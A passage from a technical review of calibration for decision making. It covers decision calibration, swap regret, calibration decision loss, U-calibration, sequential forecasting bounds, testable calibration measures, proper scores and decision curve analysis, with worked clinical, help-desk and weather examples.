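The computed loss and the real loss are both 4 on average, so the forecasts have decision calibration for this one loss function. But the clinic has swap regret, because its average loss would fall to 3 if it replaced eczema cream with antifungal cream throughout. Loss-specific calibration fails, as it should, because the average forecast of fungus among patients who get eczema cream is 0.4 but the real rate is 0.6.

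The gap closes if we keep the clinic's rule and let the loss table vary. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a fixed rule, the worst error in the computed loss over all tables of a given size equals the sum, over the actions, of the size of the average forecast error in each action's group. So the computed loss is correct for every table exactly when loss-specific calibration holds. This includes swaps, because swapping eczema cream for antifungal cream is equivalent to using a table that assigns antifungal cream's losses to eczema cream. In the example, the loss computed from the forecasts after the swap is 5, but the actual loss is 3.

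### Recalibrating for any decision with K actions

A forecaster who doesn't know its users' loss functions may still know that each user chooses among at most, say, three actions. Zhao and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that makes any model approximately decision calibrated for all loss functions with K actions. For any such loss function, the forecasts that lead to the same action form a region with flat boundaries, so the algorithm can search over these regions instead of over loss functions.

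1. Split the possible forecasts into K regions in the way that makes the total forecast error as large as possible. The total is the sum of the average errors in the regions, each weighted by the region's share of cases.
2. In each region, compute the average difference between the outcomes and the forecasts.
3. Add this difference to every forecast in the region, and adjust the result if it is no longer a valid set of probabilities.
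4. Repeat until no split has a total error above a chosen limit ε.

One round is enough for the rash forecasts. The average difference is +0.2 in both groups, so the forecasts become 0.6 and 0.8, and the clinic uses antifungal cream for everybody. In general, a correction can move some forecasts across a boundary and change which patients get the same action, so the algorithm has to search again.

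Each round reduces the average squared error of the forecasts by at least ε²/K. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε², which is a few hundred for three actions and ε = 0.1. Because the error falls every round, the algorithm also can't reach calibration by discarding information. A constant forecast has perfect decision calibration, but moving to it from an informative model would increase the squared error.

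With N labelled cases, C classes and K actions, the error in estimating the worst split is at most about K^1.5 × C/√N, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a given precision, doubling the number of classes therefore takes about four times as many cases, and doubling the number of actions takes about eight times as many. This growth is much slower than exponential. The search in step 1 is the hard part, because moving a sharp boundary changes the result in jumps. The researchers replace the sharp regions with soft ones, in which a forecast belongs partly to each region, and search by gradient descent. This enforces a slightly stronger condition than the definition requires.

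A user with a known loss table can also turn the result into forecasts with full distribution calibration by replacing each forecast with the average forecast of all cases that get the same action. At most K different forecasts remain, and every case keeps the same best response. A doctor who either treats or doesn't would see just two forecasts, both correct on average. Distribution calibration needs exponentially many samples when the forecasts must serve every possible decision at once, but not when they serve a single decision with few actions.

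### Tests on skin lesions and ImageNet

The 2021 experiments tested how well users could predict their losses. The researchers trained a network that sorted photographs into seven skin conditions with about 90% accuracy. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing. For one medically motivated loss table with two actions, treating or not, the real loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the forecasts, but the two almost matched after recalibration.

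They then drew 500 random loss tables with three actions and measured the gap between computed and real loss for each, relative to the size of the table. About five rounds of the algorithm reduced the average and largest gaps more than temperature scaling alone or Dirichlet calibration, a standard method that fits a linear map to the logarithms of the class probabilities. The decisions themselves improved only slightly, with accuracy rising by 0.40 ± 0.08 percentage points and squared error falling by 0.010.

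A harder test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The researchers varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. The algorithm reduced the gap in every case, but with 1,000 classes the reduction was smaller, and the algorithm needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes but became much worse than decision calibration as the number of classes grew. Accuracy rose by 0.30 percentage points on average.

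These results are stronger evidence for accurate loss estimates than for better decisions. In the random tables, the loss for every mistake also came from the same bell curve, whereas in medicine a few mistakes are far worse than the rest.

### Acting on forecasts that are only partly calibrated

Even when forecasts satisfy loss-specific calibration, a better decision rule may exist. Suppose two equally large groups get melanoma forecasts of 0.06 and 0.09, but their true rates are 0 and 0.15. With the original losses of 1 and 10, the doctor treats above 0.1 and so treats neither group. The average forecast and the average true rate are both 0.075, so there is no swap regret in the weaker sense. Treating both groups would raise the average loss from 0.75 to 1. But treating only the second group would lower it to 0.5, so the doctor has swap regret in the stronger sense, which *Calibration Error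 for Decision Making* (2024) also uses.

The doctor could find the better rule with labelled cases. Without them, the true rates could also be 0.15 and 0, and then treating only the second group would raise the average loss to 1.25. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026) propose a minimax rule for a cautious user who knows only which calibration conditions the forecasts meet. The rule does as well as possible in the worst case those conditions allow.

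With loss-specific calibration, the minimax rule is the best response to the forecast. The calibration condition fixes the average outcome under each action, so the best response has the same loss in every case the condition allows. In one of those cases every forecast is exactly right, and no other rule has a lower loss there, so any other rule's worst case is at least as bad. Adding more calibration conditions doesn't change this result, so one forecaster can serve many users by meeting the conditions for each of them.

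Below that level the minimax rule is more cautious. The common practice of recalibrating in bins guarantees only that each bin's average forecast is right, so the minimax rule responds to that average and ignores differences within the bin. Suppose a help desk's forecasts between 0.80 and 0.95 form one bin with an average of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, the rule sends every ticket in the bin to review, even one with a forecast of 0.94, because nothing guarantees that this ticket is safer than the others. If the help desk puts a bin boundary at 0.9, each bin's average falls on the same side of the threshold as its forecasts, and the minimax rule becomes the best response again. A user who knows nothing about the forecasts' calibration can only guard against the worst outcome, which for the doctor means treating everybody.

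Some guarantees come from ordinary training. If a network ends in a linear layer and training has fully minimised squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues tested the minimax rule for this condition on two datasets, using forecasts to choose a staffing level for a bike-sharing scheme in one and the size of a housing investment in the other. The table gives average utility, so higher is better.

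| Data | Test | Best response | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bike sharing | Worst case for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing | Worst case for best response | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The rule lost 2% to 4% of utility in ordinary conditions and recovered 5% to 7% when the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt the best response as much as the condition allowed. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely such a shift is, which can't be determined from the experiment.

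### Losses that depend on more than the average

All these results need the expected loss to be linear in the forecast. This always holds for forecasts of class probabilities, but not for forecasts of an average quantity. If a ward has 20 beds and incurs a loss only when more than 20 patients arrive, an average forecast of 18 doesn't determine the expected loss, because the average is 18 both when 18 patients arrive every day and when 10 arrive on half the days and 26 on the other half. The usual remedy is to forecast a list of features in which the loss is linear, such as the chance of more than 20 arrivals, the chance of more than 21, and so on. For rich families of loss functions, this list can be extremely long or even infinite.

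Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, prove that if users choose exact best responses, any method for checking whether a model has decision calibration needs a number of cases at least proportional to √m, where m is the number of features. The number of cases needed no longer depends on m if users respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × expected loss). With β = 2 and expected losses of 1 and 1.5, for example, a user takes the better action 73% of the time. Their algorithm can then recalibrate any starting model without increasing its squared error. The number of cases it needs grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε⁶ for a version of the 2021 algorithm adapted to finite samples, so halving ε takes 16 times as many cases instead of 64.

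Smooth responses increase regret because users sometimes deliberately choose the worse action. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* adds (ln |A| + 1)/β to the regret, which is 0.085 for two actions and β = 20. Smooth responses are also a more natural model of a population of people than of a program with a fixed threshold, which is the kind of user the √m limit applies to.

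### Task calibration for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and there are far too many strings to calibrate one by one. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) first maps the text to the few answers that matter for the task. If a model is rating how harmful a message is, "Very harmful, so five" and "Definitely a five" both become 5. The method samples 20 responses to each question, uses the share of each answer as the forecast, and recalibrates the forecasts with a map fitted on labelled cases. It then outputs the answer with the lowest expected task loss. If the recalibrated forecasts are exactly distribution calibrated, no other rule based only on the original shares can have a lower average loss. Decision calibration gives a weaker guarantee, because it compares the user's rule only with best responses for other loss functions.

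The experiments covered four open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table compares recalibration methods for the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the answer with the lowest expected loss is always chosen.

| Task | None | Temperature scaling | Decision calibration | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate an answer's correctness (average error) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Rate how similar two sentences are (average error) | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
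| Rate correctness and helpfulness together (total error) | 2.11 | 2.04 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| Answer a factual question or abstain (score, higher is better) | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm achieved most of the improvement on three of the four tasks, and the remaining gap to Dirichlet calibration is about the size of the variation between test splits. Temperature scaling hardly helped, since it has only one adjustable number and can't correct a model that favours particular ratings. Dirichlet calibration sometimes made the models behave in surprising ways. When rating correctness from 0 to 4, one recalibrated model never gave a 4, because a 3 had a lower average loss whenever the original model would have given a 4. In the abstention task, where answering is worthwhile above a 25% chance of being right, the recalibrated models answered only when the original forecast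 was above about 70%.

The gains may be smaller for much stronger models, whose ratings presumably contain fewer such habits. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, labelled cases for each task, and a new map whenever the task changes.

### Averages, hidden information and the forecaster's interests

Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration is a guarantee about average loss. Zhao and colleagues stress that the model's provider gives this guarantee to the clinic, and that the clinic can't extend it to each patient. A clinic that treats thousands of people can use the forecasts to budget before it learns any outcomes, which may take years or never become known.

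The decision rules in the comparison also use only the forecast. Extending the guarantee to a doctor who knows more, such as that both of a patient's parents had melanoma, would require multicalibration, which is calibration within many identifiable subgroups at once. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be much harder when the inputs are as complex as medical images.

A forecaster can use this freedom to steer its users. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30% chance of melanoma and half have a 2% chance, and the model can tell them apart. A company that sells the treatment could forecast 16% for every patient. The forecast is calibrated and above the treatment threshold of 10%, so the clinic treats everyone, at a loss of 1 per patient. The clinic has no swap regret, but separate forecasts would have reduced its average loss to 0.6. Tang, Fang and colleagues study this situation, with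 examples such as a power company whose forecasts encourage people to save electricity. They give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal model for the forecaster's goal among the available decision-calibrated models. A clinic can detect the pooling only by comparing the forecasts with a more informative source.

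## Calibration for decision-makers whose losses are unknown

Decision calibration covers a stated set of loss functions, but some providers can't state one. A weather service publishes one chance of rain and can't know how much each person minds getting wet. Similarly, a company that sells the same ticket-sorting model to many help desks serves customers who each have their own losses for errors and reviews. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would leave no user with any regret, but real forecasts are only roughly calibrated, so these providers need a guarantee that still holds when calibration is imperfect.

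### What a low ECE promises every user

Research on this problem usually works with payoffs, where higher is better, and assumes they lie between 0 and 1. Users with other bounded payoffs can rescale them. A user who trusts the forecast may face cases with forecast p and true rate q.

1. The expected payoff of an action is a straight line in the probability, from its payoff if the event doesn't happen to its payoff if it does. The slope is between −1 and 1, so moving the probability from q to p changes the expected payoff by at most |p − q|.
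2. The user chooses the action that is best at p. Some other action may be best at q, but at p it is no better than the user's choice.
3. Going from q to p and back again changes the comparison between the two actions by at most 2|p − q|. This is the most that the user can lose per case by trusting the forecast.

The average regret over all cases is at most 2 × ECE. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result with a factor of 4, because its payoffs run from −1 to 1.

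A provider whose model has an ECE of 0.01 can promise any user a regret of at most 2% of the range of their losses. For a help desk with losses between 0 and 10, that is 0.2 per ticket. The provider needs to know only the range of the help desk's losses to make this promise. Most users' regret will be much lower than this limit.

### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu give an example in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. On half of all days, the forecast chance of rain is 0.4, but it rains on only 20% of those days. On the other half, the forecast is 0.6, but it rains on 80%. Calibrated forecasts would be 0.2 and 0.8, so each forecast is off by 0.2 and the ECE is 0.2.

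- The first gets 1 for having an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. The action threshold is 1/2.
- The second minds carrying an umbrella less, and gets 0.5 for having one on a dry day. The threshold falls to 1/3.
- The third bets on the weather, with a payoff of 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.61 for not betting.

| User | Payoff from trusting the forecasts | Payoff after recalibration | Regret |
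|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Threshold 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Bettor | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Recalibration doesn't help the first user because it changes 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8, and neither change crosses 1/2. The second user carries an umbrella when the forecast is 0.4, although leaving it at home would be better. The bettor never bets because a guess seems to win only 60% of the time, when it would actually win 80%.

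Calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest swap regret that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can have from trusting the forecasts. Swap regret here has the stronger sense, which treats each forecast value separately. As the bettor's payoff for not betting falls towards 0.60, the bettor's regret rises towards 0.20. No user can have a regret above 0.20, so CDL in this example is 0.20, which equals ECE and is half the general limit.

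In other cases CDL is far smaller than ECE. Suppose a model spreads its forecasts evenly over 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and each one is 0.01 too high. ECE is 0.01, but Hu and Wu calculate that CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008. Any threshold falls between the forecast and the true rate for only one of the hundred values, so a user choosing between two actions makes few mistakes, whatever their threshold. By contrast, if a model always forecasts 0.99 for an event that always happens, ECE is still 0.01 but CDL is also about 0.01, since a user with a threshold of 0.995 takes the wrong action every time.

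In general, CDL lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE. The lower bound comes from a user who reports a probability and receives a payoff of 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 or 0). Reporting p when the true rate is q lowers this user's expected payoff by (p − q)², and the average of these squares is at least ECE². A CDL of zero therefore means perfect calibration.

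CDL is at least the largest regret among users with two actions, and at most twice that regret. In the rain example, the two-action user with the largest regret has a threshold just under 0.4 and a regret of 0.17.

### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a provider can do well on a standard score such as the Brier score and still fail some users. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives only forecasts of 0 and 1, each of which is right 80% of the time. The Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. A user must bet every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against rain wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Following the forecasts earns 0.3 per day, while betting on rain every day, the best response to the constant forecast, earns 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper score, a forecaster can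 match the constant forecast on that score and still do worse for some user.

Their alternative, U-calibration, compares each user's payoff from trusting the forecasts with the payoff from always taking the single action that turned out best. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall over all users with bounded payoffs. A low value means that no such user would have done much better by ignoring the forecasts and acting on the long-run average.

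Low U-calibration error is a weaker requirement than low swap regret, because the comparison includes only rules that treat every case alike. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the forecast is 3/4 on every wet day and 1/4 on every dry day. The U-calibration error is zero, since these forecasts are at least as useful to every decision-maker as a constant 1/2. But a bettor who earns 0.76 for not betting and 1 for a correct bet would never bet, even though treating 3/4 as certain rain and 1/4 as certainly dry would earn 1 every day. CDL is 0.25. A forecaster who reports the share of wet days so far can also have a U-calibration error close to zero with very poor forecasts. If it rains every day for six months and then stays dry for six, this forecaster's ECE is about 0.35.

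Kleinberg and colleagues think the choice between the two standards depends on what is being forecast. Swap regret matters when the outcome depends on someone who cares what the user does, such as an opponent in a game, because opponents can manipulate a player who has only the weaker guarantee. Kleinberg and colleagues see no obvious benefit from full calibration when the outcome is the weather. The example of the bettor who never bets is a reason to disagree, at least for users who can't keep records and work out what the forecasts really mean.

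### Forecasting in sequence

The difference between these measures matters most in the setting Foster and Vohra studied, where the forecaster predicts outcomes one at a time, with some randomness in its forecasts and no assumption about how the outcomes arise. Papers on this problem usually use the total error over T forecasts, which is T times the average. The table ignores constant factors.

| Total error over T forecasts | Best known guarantee | Proven minimum |
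|---|---|---|
| ECE | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| CDL | √T × log T | √T |
| U-calibration error | √T | √T |

The best guarantee for total ECE over T rounds of forecasting stood at order T^(2/3) from Foster and Vohra's work in 1998 until 2025, when Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit figure, 0.662942288. Dagan and colleagues also proved the highest known lower bound on the exponent, about 0.544, according to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026). The true exponent is unknown but lies between these two figures, so no forecaster can guarantee a total ECE of order √T.

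Hu and Wu's forecaster nevertheless achieves nearly that rate for CDL, for the same reason that CDL was tiny in the model with a hundred forecast values. Suppose a forecaster makes a million forecasts, using a thousand different values a thousand times each. Standard methods can keep the error at each value to about 1/√1000, or 0.032, so ECE is about 0.032. For a user with a threshold of 0.5 who gets 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, an error can lead to the wrong action only at values within 0.032 of the threshold. About 6% of forecasts fall in that range, and a wrong action there loses the user at most 0.063 on average, so the average regret over all forecasts is at most 0.004.

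The √T minimum for CDL applies even to a forecaster who knows the user's payoffs, because no forecaster can predict fair coin flips and chance alone produces regret of that order. Serving every possible user at once is therefore almost as easy as serving a known one. Driving ECE towards zero is harder, and a forecaster who fails at it may still serve every user well. These results are about very long sequences, though. At a million forecasts, log T is about 14 and T^(2/3) is only 10 times √T, so which guarantee is better depends on the constants that the rates leave out.

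The results also concern yes/no outcomes. For K possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose total regret against the best single action is of order K√T, compared with T^(K/(K+1)) for the ECE of existing calibrated forecasters, or T^(7/8) for seven skin conditions. The gap between serving decisions and reducing ECE may be much narrower for swap regret. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that when outcomes have many dimensions, the number of forecasts needed for a low ECE can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) shows that a swap regret rate that didn't worsen with the number of dimensions, whatever the number of actions, would also bring a breakthrough on ECE.

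### Harm to users and estimates from a sample

A provider with a finished model instead needs to find out from labelled cases whether the model is good enough. Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure actionable if a low value limits the harm to users, and testable if a sample of reasonable size can show whether the value is low. CDL is actionable by definition, but it isn't testable.

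*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that CDL computed on a sample can overstate the true value. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model spreads its forecasts evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeats one. Each forecast in a sample then has only one outcome, so the observed rate at that forecast is either 0 or 1, and it seems that a user could have done far better by treating each forecast as a certainty. The sample CDL is at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero.

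A better estimate can't solve this. Suppose two models both give rain forecasts very close to 0.5. In one, rain is a fair coin flip whatever the forecast. In the other, the forecast's last digits determine whether it rains, so that rain always follows 0.50013 and never follows 0.50014, with an arbitrary half of all values followed by rain. The first model has a CDL of almost zero and the second has a CDL of about 0.5. No one can tell the models apart from the data until some forecast value appears twice. With a million possible values, that takes about a thousand cases, and with unlimited values it never happens.

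Nobody could exploit the second model's pattern without learning it value by value, so one remedy is to ignore rules that require such learning. Gopalan and colleagues measure CDL against a chosen family of rules for changing the forecasts. They show that the number of cases needed depends on the family's VC dimension, which here is the largest number of forecast values that the family can divide between "act" and "don't act" in every possible way.

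| Family of rules | VC dimension | Can a sample estimate the regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that keep the order of the forecasts | 1 | Yes |
| Rules that act on at most r separate ranges of forecasts | 2r | Yes |
| Rules that change smoothly with the forecast | Unlimited | No |
| All rules | Unlimited | No |

Rules that preserve the order of forecasts have dimension 1, because they can't act on a lower forecast while declining to act on a higher one. Smooth rules can produce any pattern of actions, because they can rise and fall slightly around a user's threshold. If d is the dimension and ε the permitted error, d/ε² cases are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and at least about √d are necessary.

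### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues object that a restricted family of rules is somewhat arbitrary and can miss real errors. But they prove that no testable measure can limit the regret against all rules for users who respond to the exact forecast. They therefore propose that users round the forecast and take the best action for the rounded number, a change entirely under the users' control.

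Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), works as follows.

1. Choose a grid of evenly spaced values and round each forecast to one of its two neighbours at random, so that the average stays the same. On a grid of quarters, 0.85 becomes 1.00 with probability 40% and 0.75 with probability 60%.
2. Compute an approximation to CDL from the rounded forecasts, leaving out gaps that rounding alone could cause.
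3. Repeat for finer and coarser grids, and choose the one where the computed loss and the grid spacing are about equal. SCDL is the larger of the two.

If SCDL is at most α, a user who rounds predictions to a grid with spacing of about α has swap regret of at most 4α, however many actions there are. The error in estimating SCDL from n cases shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no measure with this kind of guarantee can do much better. Ordinary binned ECE also protects users who round first, but its estimation error shrinks only like 1/n^(1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases for binned ECE, compared with a little over four times for SCDL.

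In the accompanying experiments, SCDL varied less between samples than the other measures in most settings. It also tracked swap regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts, whereas cutoff calibration error, which is tied to order-preserving rules, did not. When the best correction preserved the order, SCDL, cutoff calibration error and ECE all did well. Chatterjee and Barber describe their rankECE as also testable and actionable under its smoothness assumption.

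The factor of 4 makes the guarantee weak for a typical user. If a help desk's losses run from 0 to 10, an SCDL of 0.05 limits its regret to 2 per ticket, but reviewing every ticket would limit its loss to 1 per ticket. Random rounding also means that two tickets with the same confidence may get different treatment, which a company might find hard to explain. Always rounding down keeps the guarantee, but the measure can then jump after a tiny change in the forecasts.

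### Competing with the best model for each loss

Even a constant forecast at the long-run average has a CDL of zero. Omniprediction sets a higher standard. An omnipredictor is a single model that, when users respond optimally to its forecasts, does about as well for each loss function as the best model for that loss in some comparison class. A help desk that most wants to avoid errors and one that is short of reviewers could then buy the same model, and neither would gain much by training its own from the class. According to Gopalan and Hu, multicalibration with respect to a rich enough collection of subgroups guarantees this. Gopalan and colleagues prove a narrower version for recalibration. With enough labelled cases, isotonic regression produces one set of forecasts that does about as well, for every bounded proper loss, as the best order-preserving correction for that loss. A provider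 can recalibrate this way without knowing its customers' losses.

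## Scores that measure how useful confidence is

The guarantees for unknown losses limit how much a user can lose by trusting one model, but someone choosing between two models needs a number that ranks the models as their users would. Neither ECE nor calibration decision loss can do this, since both are zero for a constant forecast at the long-run average. Most researchers report accuracy instead. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that more than half of the relevant papers at two of the conferences reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers reported a proper score.

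### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

If a choice between two actions has an action threshold c, and we count only the avoidable losses and scale them to add up to 1, then acting when the event doesn't happen loses c, and failing to act when it does happen loses 1 − c. At the help desk, the event is that the pick is right. The avoidable loss is 9 for acting on a wrong pick and 1 for reviewing a right one, which scale to 0.9 and 0.1.

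Now suppose that many users see the same forecast f and that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

1. If the event happens, the users with thresholds of f or more fail to act, and each loses 1 − c. The average over all users is the integral of 1 − c from f to 1, which is (1 − f)²/2.
2. If the event doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below f act, and each loses c. The average is the integral of c from 0 to f, which is f²/2.
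3. Either way, the result is half the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss of these users.

For example, a confidence of 0.8 in a wrong pick causes an average loss of 0.32 and adds 0.64 to the total for the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

Other distributions of thresholds produce other scores. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits Schervish (1989) with the general theorem that every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes/no outcome is a weighted average of these threshold losses. Conversely, any such weighted average is a proper score, because the true probability leads every user to the best action and so minimizes the expected average.

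The weighting can change which of two models scores better. The perfectly calibrated models A (confidences of 1.0 and 0.6) and B (0.9 and 0.4) make the same picks, but users with thresholds above about 0.73 lose less with A, and those with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.73 lose less with B.

| Measure | Weight on threshold c | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | 0.12 | 0.12 | Tie |
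| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.34 | 0.39 | A |
| Accuracy in calling picks right or wrong | All at 0.5 | 80% | 84% | B |
| ECE | None fits | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Log loss gives the same weight to every doubling of the ratio between the losses from the two kinds of mistake, so ratios from 50:1 to 100:1 count as much as those from 1:1 to 2:1. The Brier score puts half its weight on ratios between 1:3 and 3:1. Accuracy weights both mistakes equally.

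### Which measures match some set of users

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to test evaluation measures of any kind. The paper starts with a family of decisions, such as all yes/no decisions with thresholds between 0 and 1. A measure is decision-aligned with the family if, for some weighting of those decisions, it always ranks two sets of forecasts by their weighted average loss, including ties. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy are all decision-aligned for yes/no decisions, with the weights in the table.

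Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't a weighted sum of losses from yes/no decisions, whatever the weights. Suppose two tickets fall in the same bin and the model picks correctly for one and wrongly for the other, so accuracy in the bin is 0.5. If confidence in the wrong pick is 0.6, ECE is 0 when confidence in the right pick is 0.4, but 0.1 when it is 0.6, so lower confidence in the right pick gives a better score. If confidence in the wrong pick is 0.4, the order reverses. But the loss from yes/no decisions is a sum over tickets, so whether changing one forecast helps can't depend on the forecast for another ticket.

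The same argument rules out measures based on ranking. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven standard measures they considered is aligned when the user instead selects a fixed number of top cases, because only the selected cases affect the result.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a low ECE limits every user's regret, because two models can both stay within that limit while the one with the higher ECE has the lower loss.

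### Choosing the weights openly

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing a family of decisions and a plausible weighting over them, then using the weighted average loss as the measure. They call these measures prior-weighted utility metrics. For yes/no decisions, they chose a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at a threshold of 0.1. Its median is 0.148, where a missed event is about 5.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Ninety percent of the weight lies between ratios of 1.7:1 and 29:1.

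They tested this on ten types of model and five public datasets. They compared each measure's ranking of the models with the ranking by decision loss, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. The table gives medians over 100 repeats.

| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
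| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The new metric did best on all five, but the researchers drew the test thresholds from the same Beta(2, 10) distribution, which favours it. The better of log loss and the Brier score was only 0.07 to 0.15 behind. When the users selected a fixed number of top cases, the median τ of a metric built for that task ranged from −0.11 to 1.00 across datasets.

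Three case studies used real payoffs instead. In one, a Belgian wind farm decided how much electricity to sell a day ahead and faced a penalty if its forecast was wrong. The median τ between metric and payoff was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for two prior-weighted metrics. Schneider and colleagues describe the new metrics' agreement with the payoffs as stable and positive, but 0.16 is weak, and both metrics' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges included negative values. A prior-weighted metric had the strongest agreement with payoffs in credit approval and the second strongest in peer-to-peer lending.

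### Are the standard weightings unreasonable?

Schneider and colleagues call the weightings behind accuracy, the Brier score and log loss "pathological" because accuracy puts all its weight on one threshold, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and log loss puts unlimited weight on the extremes. The criticism of accuracy is fair, since few users find false positives and false negatives exactly equally bad.

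The objection to the Brier score is weaker. A vendor who doesn't know how bad each mistake is for its customers has no reason to favour one threshold over another, so the Brier score's even weighting is reasonable. The Beta(2, 10) weighting suits cases where missing the event is the worse mistake, such as detecting a disease. But the help desk's event is that the pick is right, and its threshold of 0.9 gets almost no weight. The help desk would have to reverse the curve, whereas swapping the labels doesn't change the Brier score.

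Schneider and colleagues' own results also support using the Brier score, which did about as well as the new metric on problems with more than two classes. When they moved the peak of the test thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the new metric's agreement with the decisions fell only slightly. If the weighting made a great difference on these datasets, a metric weighted toward the wrong end of the threshold range should have done badly.

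An even weighting is harder to defend when the costs are partly known. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares tests and models in four common clinical scenarios and finds that the Brier score ranks them inappropriately in each.

Log loss has a different problem because its weight grows without limit at decision thresholds near 0 and 1, where one of the two kinds of error does almost no harm and making the same decision in every case works nearly as well as using any model. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that a single error made with complete confidence makes the average log loss infinite, while the Brier score stays bounded.

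### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors usually know something about costs. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 for this situation. It plots net benefit, the measure that Van Calster and Vickers used in their simulations, against the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula

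net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w,

where sensitivity is the share of sick patients the test identifies, specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, and w is the odds at the threshold.

Their example is a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a prostate cancer blood test, 10% of whom have a dangerous cancer. A second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, so w is 1/9, and the net benefit of following the test is

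0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03.

This is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A biopsy for every man has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0, the same as no biopsies. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds gives the curve. The test does better than both of these policies at thresholds between about 7% and 31%. Vickers and colleagues also plot a prediction model, which has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where a biopsy for everyone is best. They stop the plot at 20% because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably require a higher risk before choosing a biopsy.

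At any one threshold, net benefit ranks models the same way decision loss does. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the prevalence minus the ratio of the scaled loss to 1 − c. In the example, the scaled loss is 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.063, so net benefit is 0.1 − 0.063/0.9 = 0.03, as before. A decision curve assumes no weighting of thresholds, since readers find their own threshold on it. But when two curves cross, the analysis doesn't determine which model is better overall.

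### The Behavioral Alignment Score

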